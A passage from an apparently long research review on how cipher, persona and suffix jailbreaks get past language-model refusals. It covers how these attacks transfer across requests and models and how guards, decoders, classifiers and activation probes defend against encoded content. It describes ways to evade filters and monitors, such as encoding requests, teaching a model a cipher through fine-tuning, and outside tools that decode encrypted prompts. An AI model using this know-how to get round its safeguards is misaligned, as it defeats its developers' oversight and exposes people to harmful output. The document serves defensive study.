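| Translate a harmful text that the user supplies | Broken link | Behaviour only: models declined when asked to check the text first |
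| Assemble a word from letters | Late recognition | Interventions, but on one prompt in one model |
| Complete a programming task | Missed harm in the prompt, partial recognition in the reply | Measurements in two small models |
| Decode Base64 or a cipher | Unsettled | Behaviour and probes |

Copying and reversal are missing because none of these studies measured the harm signal during either operation. When a model copies plain text, the most likely failure is a broken link, since the model can read the harmful words as it copies them.

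Personas and rewording are missing for a different reason. Neither requires the model to transform anything. Yet in Llama, the persona produced the clearest broken link, and rewording produced late recognition. These failures can therefore arise with or without operations on text, which weakens the case for giving such operations a special role in explaining jailbreaks.

Ciphers are the standard example of a content-independent operation, but they have the least direct evidence. The nearest substitute in the activation studies is the code jailbreak, which is not very similar. A programming task can disguise the harm through the kind of task while leaving the words of the request readable, whereas a cipher changes the characters but not the task. Once a model has decoded the characters, it may have a normal harm signal, much as if it had read the request in plain English. Or the signal may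 appear only in the later layers, after the point where refusal usually forms.

To find out why harmful requests written in cipher get past refusal, researchers would have to take a model that reads a cipher reliably, give it matched harmful and harmless requests in that cipher, and measure the harm and refusal directions before it writes anything. If the harm signal was at its usual strength and the model still answered, the failure would be in the link between recognizing harm and refusing. If the signal appeared only after the model had written out the plain words, the model would have recognized the harm too late.

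## Whether jailbreaks built on these operations transfer

The argument's last premise is that jailbreaks built on content-independent operations transfer because the operation is the same for every request, and perhaps in every model. A jailbreak can transfer between requests or between models. Transfer can also happen between kinds of jailbreak, if the weakness that lets a persona work also lets a cipher work. Content independence supports a clear prediction only about transfer between requests, because the same cipher can encode any request. It gives much less reason to expect that a persona and a cipher exploit the same weakness, or that two developers' models will fail on the same prompt.

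### From one request to another

Someone who can write one request in Base64 can write any other request in Base64 in the same way. A rewording, by contrast, may need fresh work each time. But a disguise that fits every request may still fail on many of them. Roughly,

chance of success = chance of decoding × chance of no refusal once decoded.

Content independence affects the first factor. A model that applies the same rule to any text should decode most requests about equally well, except for long ones and those with rare names. The second factor depends on how the model responds to the decoded request, which can vary with the content.

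GPT-4 answered only about a third of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues sent it in Base64, although all used the same encoding. Chu and colleagues saw a similar effect with unencoded harmful text. The same nine tasks produced many more harmful replies for graphic violence than for hate.

A fixed prompt can also work on nearly every request without involving any operation on text, so wide transfer between requests does not show that an operation is responsible. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) combined 352 harmful requests with 26 kinds of jailbreak. On Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, one persona drew harmful replies to 97% of the requests. A jailbreak that placed the request among poetry tasks worked on 33%, and one that restricted the format of the reply worked on 26%. All three added the same text to every request, so using fixed text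 does not guarantee transfer.

Optimised suffixes help explain why some requests are easier targets than others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses 10,000 suffixes per model and identifies three quantities that help predict whether a suffix transfers:

- how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix
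- how far the suffix pushes the model's state away from refusal along that direction
- how far the suffix moves the state in other directions

Suppose a model's state is described by two numbers, the first of which measures its component along the refusal direction. If the request alone gives (4, 2) and the request with the suffix gives (1, 6), the initial reading is 4, the push away from refusal is 4 − 1 = 3, and the sideways shift is 6 − 2 = 4. The initial reading depends only on the request, so the same suffix should work more easily on some requests than on others. Semantic similarity between prompts predicted transfer only weakly.

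The study did not cover ciphers, but a similar limit probably applies to them. A cipher can disguise any request, but a model with a strong tendency to refuse a particular request may still do so after decoding it.

### Undoing one jailbreak with another

If two kinds of jailbreak exploit the same weakness, undoing the effect of one should also undo the effect of the other. Ball and colleagues tested this in seven open models. For each kind of jailbreak, they subtracted the model's state at the end of a request without the jailbreak from its state at the end of the same request with it. They averaged this difference over 282 requests to get a "jailbreak vector".

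In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, vectors from different kinds of jailbreak pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. The researchers then subtracted a vector from the residual stream while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. The table shows the percentage that still succeeded, averaged separately over vectors from the same kind of jailbreak and from other kinds. For the last column, they first removed the part of each vector that lay along a harmfulness direction.

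| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2 | 2.3 | 48.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5 | 2.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3 | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| MPT 7B | 71.4 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3 | 0.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.3 | 2.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2 | 14.1 | 35.4 |

A random vector of the same size stopped between 15% and 43% of the jailbreaks, so jailbreaks are fairly easy to disrupt. But the jailbreak vectors stopped nearly all of them and usually produced a direct refusal, whereas random vectors sometimes produced an irrelevant answer. The last two figures in the final column are identical, and Ball and colleagues give identical standard deviations for them, so one may be a copying error.

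Subtracting the vectors also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 16 percentage points for Qwen and by up to 5 for the other models. Qwen was also the model in which subtracting them stopped almost every jailbreak, so some of that success may come from damage to the model. A fairer test would also count how often the models refuse harmless requests.

Removing the harmfulness part of the vectors made them much less effective in every model except MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks mostly share one mechanism, making the request seem less harmful to the model, but that it is not the only one. They checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it makes a model refuse harmless questions. Zhao and colleagues found that a refusal direction also passes this check, so the shared part may include some of the decision to refuse.

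The size of the drop in harmfulness also did not predict how often a jailbreak succeeded. One persona lowered harmfulness relatively little in Qwen but worked on about 96% of requests.

These experiments excluded Base64 and ROT13, so they don't show whether ciphers share the mechanism. They did include a jailbreak that split the request into fragments for the model to join. The vector from that jailbreak stopped almost all the others in both Vicuna models, although most of them involved no such operation. So a jailbreak built on an operation can affect the inside of a model in much the same way as other jailbreaks do.

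The researchers also made a vector from requests translated into Italian, though translation had failed as a jailbreak. This vector was much less similar to the others. This is only one example, but it suggests that the shared change accompanies getting past refusal and doesn't result from changing the form of the request.

### Predicting success on an unseen kind

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed, based on the model's state at the last token of the prompt. Probes trained on all 35 methods were right more than 80% of the time on three of five models and at least 70% on the other two.

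The researchers then took the ten most successful methods, left out one at a time, and trained a probe on the other nine. If all jailbreaks worked through one simple feature, the probe should have detected it in the omitted method. The table shows the probes' average accuracy on omitted methods and the success rate of the strongest jailbreak on each model.

| Model | Strongest jailbreak (%) | Linear probe (%) | Small neural network (%) |
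|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 35 | 47 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 62 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 64 | 55 |
| Ministral 8B | Over 90 | 79 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Over 60 | 41 | 51 |

Kirch and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% expected from random guessing, which is too low a baseline for some models. The test sets seem to have contained every attempt by the held-out method, so successes and failures were not equally common. No method worked on Llama 3.2 3B more than about 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been right at least about 86% of the time.

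The real probes did much worse than that, but they may still have learned something general. Their training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so their poor results may come from predicting success too often for methods that rarely work. A better test would check whether, within an unseen method, a probe gives higher scores to successful attempts than to failed ones.

The probes' high accuracy on familiar methods is also ambiguous, because the methods differed widely in how often they worked. A probe could do well by identifying the method and predicting from its success rate. It would then fail on a new method, even one that exploited the same weakness as a familiar method. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes couldn't capture.

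### Whether the two results conflict

The two results are compatible because reversing a jailbreak's effect is a different task from predicting its success. Suppose a model refuses when the first of two numbers in its state is high. A persona changes the state by (−4, 3), and splitting the request into fragments changes it by (−4, −1). The cosine similarity between these changes is

(16 − 3) / (5 × √17) ≈ 0.63,

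which is within the range that Ball and colleagues found. Subtracting either change raises the first number by 4, so either one restores refusal in both cases. But a probe trained on personas might rely on the second number, which is a good sign of a persona. It would then misjudge the fragments, for which that number falls.

An experiment by Kirch and colleagues also points to a shared component. They used their probes, which were trained on jailbreaks, to change the models' states while the models responded to 100 harmful requests written in plain language, with no jailbreak. Pushing the states towards those the neural-network probe associated with failed jailbreaks cut compliance from 21.0% to 4.8%.

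Different jailbreaks most likely produce a similar weakening of refusal through different mechanisms. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that personas, rewordings and code affect the harm signal differently. None of this evidence shows that different ciphers share a mechanism, let alone that ciphers and personas do.

### Twenty models and 33 jailbreaks

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, studies jailbreak transfer between 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined 313 harmful requests with 33 kinds of jailbreak to make 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. They used a language model to judge whether the replies gave harmful help.

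Repeated sampling matters because a model chooses its words partly at random. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten replies' scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Angell (2026), one of the researchers, said in a talk that even ten replies were far too few to measure rare failures.

The hypothesis was that jailbreaks transfer more often between models that represent text in similar ways. The numbers in two models' vectors have no common meaning, and the vectors may differ in length, so the researchers compared which prompts each model treats as alike:

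1. They ran about 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded its state at the last token, in a middle or later layer.
2. For every prompt, they found the 100 others whose states were closest to it in that model.
3. They measured how far two models agreed about these neighbours.

For example, if 28 of a prompt's 100 neighbours in one model are also among its neighbours in the other, the overlap is 0.28. Two unrelated lists would share about one neighbour, for an overlap of 0.01.

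Across all pairs of models, similarity was only weakly related to transfer, but no very similar pair had low transfer. The relation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. How well the jailbreak worked on the first model also predicted transfer.

Models from the same family had more similar representations than models from different families. But they may also have had similar training data and safety training, so the correlation doesn't show that similar representations cause transfer. A listener at Angell's talk also argued that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different things.

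Angell accepted that such cases could exist, but argued that harmless prompts made the test harder, so finding a correlation with them was stronger evidence. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't address the objection that similar representations are not enough for jailbreaks to transfer. In practice, for example, suffixes made for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model do not reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or the other way round.

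### Making two models more alike

To test for causation, the researchers made some models more similar by distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". They used three pairs of models from different families and took only answers to harmless prompts from each teacher. They also trained each student on its own refusals of harmful requests, because training on harmless answers alone would have destroyed its safety training. In one pair, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

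The researchers then selected the jailbreaks that worked well on the student and measured their average success on the teacher. The average rose in all three pairs, and it rose more in the larger models.

The rise came from a change in which jailbreaks worked on the student. The set of jailbreaks was fixed and the teacher had not changed, so no jailbreak had become more effective against the teacher. Suppose four jailbreaks work on the student at first, and their success rates on the teacher are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, for an average of 0.4. If the student learns to refuse the last one, the average over the other three rises to about 0.53.

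One persona prompt worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it refused the persona much more often, even though those answers included no refusals. This distillation made the two models respond more alike, which in this case made Qwen safer.

A second test is better evidence of a causal effect. The researchers optimised new suffixes against each student before and after distillation, so the prompts differed between the two conditions. In all three pairs, the suffixes made after distillation worked on the teacher more often. The gain was small for the smallest pair and roughly half or more for the larger two. The evidence is still limited to three pairs, one training run for each and one kind of optimised attack.

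Jailbreak suffixes contain no instruction to transform anything, so greater similarity between models can increase transfer without any content-independent operation. A shared operation could also increase transfer, but transfer between two models is poor evidence for one unless researchers also account for how similar the models are.

### Shared text and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal states. Models can receive the same text or image, but each represents it in its own way. An attack on the input may therefore transfer even when an attack on the internal states does not.

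For example, two networks might receive a pair of numbers and have to output the first. One stores the pair in order and outputs the first stored number, while the other stores it in reverse and outputs the second. Given (4, 2), both output 4. Lowering the first input by 3 changes both outputs to 1. But lowering the first *stored* number by 3 changes only the first network's output, because the other network stored the 4 second.

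The paper proves a result of this kind for two networks that give the same output for every input but represent it differently. It then reports three sets of experiments:

- Attacks on the internal states of image classifiers worked as well as ordinary attacks on images but did not transfer.
- Attacks on the internal states of language models jailbroke those models but did not transfer to others.
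- For models that take both images and text, attacks on the input transferred to new models. Attacks on internal states could also transfer if the models represented images in similar enough ways.

The proof covers the extreme case where two networks always give the same output, so any input that fools one must fool the other. Real chat models agree only roughly, and transfer depends on whether they agree about what to refuse. The experiments are therefore more informative about jailbreaks than the proof.

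*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* uses the same idea to explain why jailbreaks hidden in images seldom transfer. The part of a model that converts an image into vectors is specific to that model, so changing the image in effect attacks a representation that other models don't share. Text reaches different models in a more standard form, though each model still splits it into tokens in its own way.

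Ciphers, personas and suffixes are all text, so the same prompt can be given to different language models. This helps explain how a text jailbreak can transfer at all, but not why some kinds transfer better than others. A cipher also depends on each model's ability to read it.

### Why personas transfer more often than ciphers

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, although a persona requires no operation on the request. If jailbreaks transferred mainly because models share content-independent operations, ciphers should instead be among the most transferable. The conference paper's explanation is that jailbreaks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

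Angell's categories are broader than the terms used so far suggest. His persona group includes rewordings and appeals to authority. His example of a cipher-based jailbreak deletes some letters, so it loses information and isn't a reversible encoding. The comparison is therefore between natural-language jailbreaks and altered text. It still counts against the fourth premise, because it is the altered text that requires some decoding by the model.

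There is a simple reply, which is that many of the models could not read the ciphers. Suppose that one model has a 0.9 chance of decoding a request and a 0.5 chance of not refusing once it has decoded it. The jailbreak succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

A second model has only a 0.1 chance of decoding the request, but is just as likely not to refuse it afterwards. The probability of success is then

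0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The jailbreak is nine times as successful on the first model, even though refusal is equally weak in both. Someone who looked only at harmful replies would conclude that the second model was safer or that the jailbreak depended on a quirk of the first. A persona in plain language needs no decoding, so if it weakened refusal to the same degree, it would succeed half the time on both models.

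The choice of models makes this reply plausible. Fourteen of the 20 models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and open models of that size are often poor at ciphers. Angell himself said that an altered request can become too obscure for the model to understand. In his example, the model answered with ordinary advice about connecting to a computer remotely, which didn't help with the harmful request.

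Ciphers may also have transferred less because they worked less well on the first model. Angell said persona-style jailbreaks were the most successful and the most transferable, and the study found that success on the first model predicts transfer. Comparing a persona and a cipher that work equally often on one model would control for this.

### When models can read the cipher

The reply about decoding supports a narrower version of the premise, in which a cipher transfers among the models that can decode it. Results from Wei and colleagues fit this version, since the success of their Base64 jailbreak depended more on whether a model could decode the text than on who had trained it. The jailbreak worked about equally often on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, but hardly ever on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow the encoding.

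Models that can read the same encoding may still refuse at different rates. Tülu, Llama and Qwen could all read one encoding tested by Zhang and colleagues, but they refused 44%, 59% and 86% of harmful requests in it, respectively. If each had a 90% chance of decoding a request, the share decoded and not refused would be about 50% for Tülu, 37% for Llama and 13% for Qwen. This calculation is only illustrative, because some of the "refusals" were repetitions and a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless. Even so, the differences are too large for decoding alone to explain.

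The template that announced an encoded request also affected Llama's refusals far more than Qwen's. Rivasseau's uneven results for leading commercial models suggest that such differences aren't limited to small models, though differences in decoding could partly explain them.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong. A shared operation makes it easy to apply a jailbreak to new requests, and the jailbreak usually works only if the model can perform that operation. But persona jailbreaks transfer without a shared operation, and models that can perform the same operation can still differ in what they refuse.

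### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out how much of the gap between personas and ciphers comes from decoding, researchers would need to measure decoding and refusal separately on the same models. They could start with models from several developers that decode a given cipher almost perfectly, as tested on harmless text similar in length and vocabulary to the harmful requests.

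Each model would then receive the same harmful requests in plain language, in the cipher and with a persona, along with matched harmless requests in every form. Judges would score the replies for refusal and for useful harmful content, and the researchers would compute the harm gap for each form.

A second way to test the explanations against each other would be to compare models of different sizes from one family, preferably with similar safety training. Larger models usually decode better, so researchers could check whether the cipher jailbreak succeeds more often as decoding improves, and whether models still refuse correctly decoded requests at the same rate.

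| Explanation | Models that all read the cipher well | Models in one family that differ in decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models cannot decode | The cipher transfers about as often as an equally successful persona | Success rises in proportion to decoding |
| Ciphers depend on quirks of each model | The cipher still transfers less often than the persona | Success has no steady relation to decoding |

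If both explanations are partly right, the gap would narrow among good decoders but not close. The researchers should also repeat the test with a second cipher that the models decode equally well, because Zhang and colleagues found that one model can refuse far more often in one encoding than in another.

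## What safeguards can do about encoded content

Developers can supplement a model's own refusals with a separate program that reads the prompt, the reply or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. This filter may be a list of forbidden words or another language model, often called a guard or a classifier. Encoded text is hard to filter because the program may not be able to decode it.

### The argument that filtering is impossible

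Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that the difficulty has no solution for a filter that reads only the reply and judges it by its meaning. Their argument has three premises:

1. The model can rewrite its reply under any reversible rule g that a user describes, so that it outputs g(x) in place of x.
2. If a text x is forbidden, g(x) is forbidden too whenever the recipient can reverse g. Encrypted advice on tax fraud is as useful as the plain version to someone with the key.
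3. The filter doesn't know which rules the recipient can reverse.

They conclude that the filter must allow every text or none. Suppose there are only four possible replies, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. One reversible rule swaps A and D and leaves B and C unchanged. When the filter receives A, the model may have written D and then applied this rule, so by the second premise the filter must forbid A. Other rules swap D with B or C, so the filter must forbid those too. It can avoid forbidding all four only by forbidding none.

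The conclusion follows, but only under a very strict standard, where the filter must block any text that might be a disguised version of a forbidden one. A real filter can go by probability and allow a reply that reads like a cake recipe, because such replies are nearly always just cake recipes.

The proof also needs rules that swap one particular text with another, such as a certain recipe with a certain piece of tax advice. Such a rule is a codebook with special entries, so it isn't content-independent, and whoever wrote the entry must already have had the tax advice. Far fewer rules work on any text, as letter shifts do, and most of those turn prose into something that plainly isn't prose. A few hide a message in ordinary-looking sentences, but this takes much more text.

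For prompts, Glukhov and colleagues use a different result, Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine what every program does. Because a prompt can contain a program, no filter can judge every prompt correctly. They accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

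### How far the premises hold

Real models can't follow every reversible rule. Llama 3.1 8B failed at most of the ciphers that Gross and colleagues tried, although GPT-5 handled them almost perfectly. Disguises can also make a model worse at the task. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice science test on which it normally scored 74.2%. Under two jailbreaks that disguised both the question and the answer, it scored 49% and 32.3%. Guessing would give about 25%. The gap between the two jailbreaks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that impairs the model less.

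A filter can also search a limited range of rules more easily. The English alphabet allows only 25 letter shifts, so a filter could undo each one and check the results.

Glukhov and colleagues expected outside tools, such as programs that run code, to supply abilities the model lacked. Reports from August 2026, including SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* and Townsend's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, show that an outside tool can do the decoding, so a check on the prompt alone comes too early, while the content is still encoded.

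The argument allows for a filter as capable as the model, which is what Wei and colleagues recommended, but running one takes a lot of computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve in less than a set time. The filter fails because it doesn't have enough time to solve a puzzle that the model can solve.

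The model in that proof is contrived, as the paper acknowledges. But *Unread or Unenforced* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work by Fairoze and colleagues exploited the same gap in computing power against four commercial systems and 14 open guards. The proof does not rule out a filter that uses as much computing power as the model, or one that reads the model's internal states.

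A filter could also block everything it can't read, but that would include content people send for harmless reasons. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, gives examples such as a user who wants a greeting decoded from Base64 and another who asks why a space appears as a code in web addresses. The paper pairs each example with a risky request of a similar form, so a guard that reacted only to the form would misjudge one request in each pair.

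The third premise is the easiest to avoid. If a user explains the rule to the model in the prompt, a filter that reads the prompt along with the reply has the rule too. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover such filters, and they didn't consider methods that read a model's internal states. Developers have since built both such filters and such methods, along with systems that decode the text before judging it and models that reason about a request before they answer.

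### Decoding before judging

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a set of decoders in front of LlamaGuard, an open guard model from Meta. One program decodes Base64, another undoes letter shifts, and a third detects other languages and sends the text to Google's translation service. LlamaGuard then checks the resulting plain English. The researchers also trained the guard further on jailbreaks, adjusting only 0.05% of its parameters. They tested the system on more than 22,000 prompts, with ten kinds of jailbreak, some of which involved no encoding.

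| System | Jailbreak prompts blocked (%) |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 57.65 |
| With decoding | 76.23 |
| With extra training | 91.67 |
| With both | 92.09 |

Decoding added 18.6 percentage points on its own but only 0.4 once the guard had the extra training. The trained guard may have learned either to read the encodings or to block text that looks encoded. Only a test on harmless prompts in the same encodings could show which.

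Yang and colleagues combine the blocking rate and the false-alarm rate into a single score, a geometric mean. If the score is the square root of (share of jailbreaks blocked × share of harmless prompts allowed), then the guard with extra training alone, which blocked 91.67% of jailbreaks and scored 95.31%, allowed about 99.1% of harmless prompts (0.9531² / 0.9167). The full system's score of 96.44% doesn't fit this formula. The system blocked 92.09% of jailbreaks, so its score could not exceed 95.96% (√0.9209) even with no false alarms. Its blocking rate and score may come from different sets of prompts.

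The Base64 and letter-shift decoders need very little computing power, but translation requires a call to another service, and the 8-billion-parameter guard still has to read every prompt. The larger limitation is that each decoder handles only the form it was written for.

Decoding a prompt first also helps only when the guard can't read the encoded text. A guard might detect the harm in an encoded prompt and still label it safe, just as a chat model can detect harm and still answer. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried to separate these two failures in two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They encoded 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics in 19 ways. They used a probe fitted on plain English to test whether the harm was readable from the guard's residual stream, and took the guard's verdict from its scores for "safe" and "unsafe".

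At first the probe seemed to work on 17 of the 19 forms in one guard and 12 in the other. But the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, even after encoding. Controlling for length left six forms in the first guard and seven in the second. The researchers then dropped any form on which the probe did little better than on text that the guard's underlying model could not decode, which left four for each guard. The discarded results included the largest from the first analysis, in which a guard had appeared to understand a cipher but blocked none of the text written in it.

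When a light disguise left the letters in place, the probe could detect the harm in 8 of 100 harmful prompts that one guard labeled "safe" and in 7 of 100 that the other did. This result held up in both guards after the researchers also tested the probe on prompts it had not seen in plain English. A decoder would not obviously help with these prompts. On true ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts, and the probe could not establish whether the guards had read the rest. The guards seldom blocked text merely because it looked encoded, whereas the Llama chat model refused nearly all harmless requests in one encoding.

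### Reasoning before answering

A model can also do the decoding itself and judge the result before it replies. OpenAI introduced a way to train this in December 2024, in *Deliberative alignment*. The training has three main steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It shows the model the relevant part of its written safety policy alongside each prompt and collects the model's reasoning and answers. It then removes the policy text and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so the model learns to recall the policy unaided.
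3. It applies reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that can see the policy.

In OpenAI's example, o1 received a request in a letter-shift cipher. It wrote out the plain text in its reasoning, recognised that the user wanted help hiding from the police, compared this with the policy and refused. Decoding the request first gives a model that recognises harm late a chance to recognise it before starting to answer.

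OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless requests. But the comparison covers jailbreaks in general, and the cipher is a single example. Written reasoning needs no separate filter, but it uses extra tokens on each request.

Later work has examined whether the method works on other models and what it leaves unsolved. Jin, Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested detailed written rules on open models, which usually reason less well than OpenAI's, and proposed adding example cases to the rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the unsafe behaviour that remains after safety training to the base model. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, warn that visible reasoning can leak harmful information, a particular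 concern when it contains a decoded request. They try to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. For GPT-5, OpenAI added the training that scores the safety of the final answer.

### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Its developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and it raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Participants in a public contest to break it found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

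The reply classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could miss harm in a reply that made sense only alongside the prompt, a weakness Glukhov and colleagues would have predicted. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and then keeps checking the reply against it as the model writes.

This was more expensive, so they added a cheap first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe on the model's own activations. When the probe is suspicious, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system computes

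final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. The classifier's negative score reduces the suspicion indicated by the probe's score but doesn't cancel it.

The researchers tested each version by paying people to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

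| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050 |

The last row records one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average. If the discoveries were independent, the chance of at most one would be e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%, so this row alone is weak evidence of an improvement. Pooling the three systems that judge the prompt and reply together gives stronger evidence. They had eight serious jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, compared with the 18 or 19 expected at the first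 system's rate. The comparison is imperfect because the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

Nobody in the paid tests found a universal jailbreak for the last two systems. Experts working outside those tests found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The results also pool every kind of jailbreak, so they don't show how well the system handles ciphers.

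The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the first paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the redesign accounts for little of the drop. The reduction in computing power is much clearer. If the older system added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, the final system adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%.

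### Reading the model's activations

A separate filter may be unable to decode a message that the model can. A probe on the model's activations avoids this mismatch because it uses whatever decoding the model has already done. It also takes far less compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Used alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, their probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

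*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) reports the most direct test on ciphers. It studies services that let customers fine-tune a developer's model. A customer could teach the model a cipher through fine-tuning and then use it in prompts without explaining it, so a filter that reads both prompt and reply wouldn't have the cipher's rule. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B on several ciphers and on harmless tasks, then trained one probe on activations from all the copies. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each monitor detected in three ciphers left out of the probe's training.

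| Monitor | Letter substitution | Message hidden in ordinary text | Number grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Separate Claude model | 100 | 80.7 | 100 |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 99.7 | 88.5 | 99.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The probe was the most consistent, though not the best on every cipher. A probe trained only on plain English did poorly on new ciphers, but adding one family of ciphers to its training improved it sharply. The researchers dropped two stronger ciphers they had planned to include because the model could not learn to write harmful replies in them, which is more evidence against the first premise of the impossibility argument. They did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

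*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites this study as showing that probes are a stronger defence than language models against ciphers. The study can't quite support that, because its harmless requests came from the copies trained on ordinary tasks, and none were in cipher. A probe that detected only whether text was enciphered would have scored just as well. The researchers had also told both language-model monitors to reject encrypted messages. Blocking all enciphered text may be acceptable in a fine-tuning service where it has no legitimate use, but a general chatbot that did this would turn away harmless users.

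*OMNIGUARD* (2025) reports more modest results for a classifier that reads layers chosen because they represent the same content similarly in different languages. The classifier averaged 86.2% accuracy across 53 natural languages and 73.1% across 20 ciphers and other artificial encodings.

A probe also can't detect harm that the model never represents, and training that couples harmfulness to refusal can't make the model refuse it. In the code jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues tested on Llama, for example, signs of harm appeared only during the reply. A probe applied only to the prompt would miss such a request, but one that also runs during the reply, as Anthropic's does, could still catch it.
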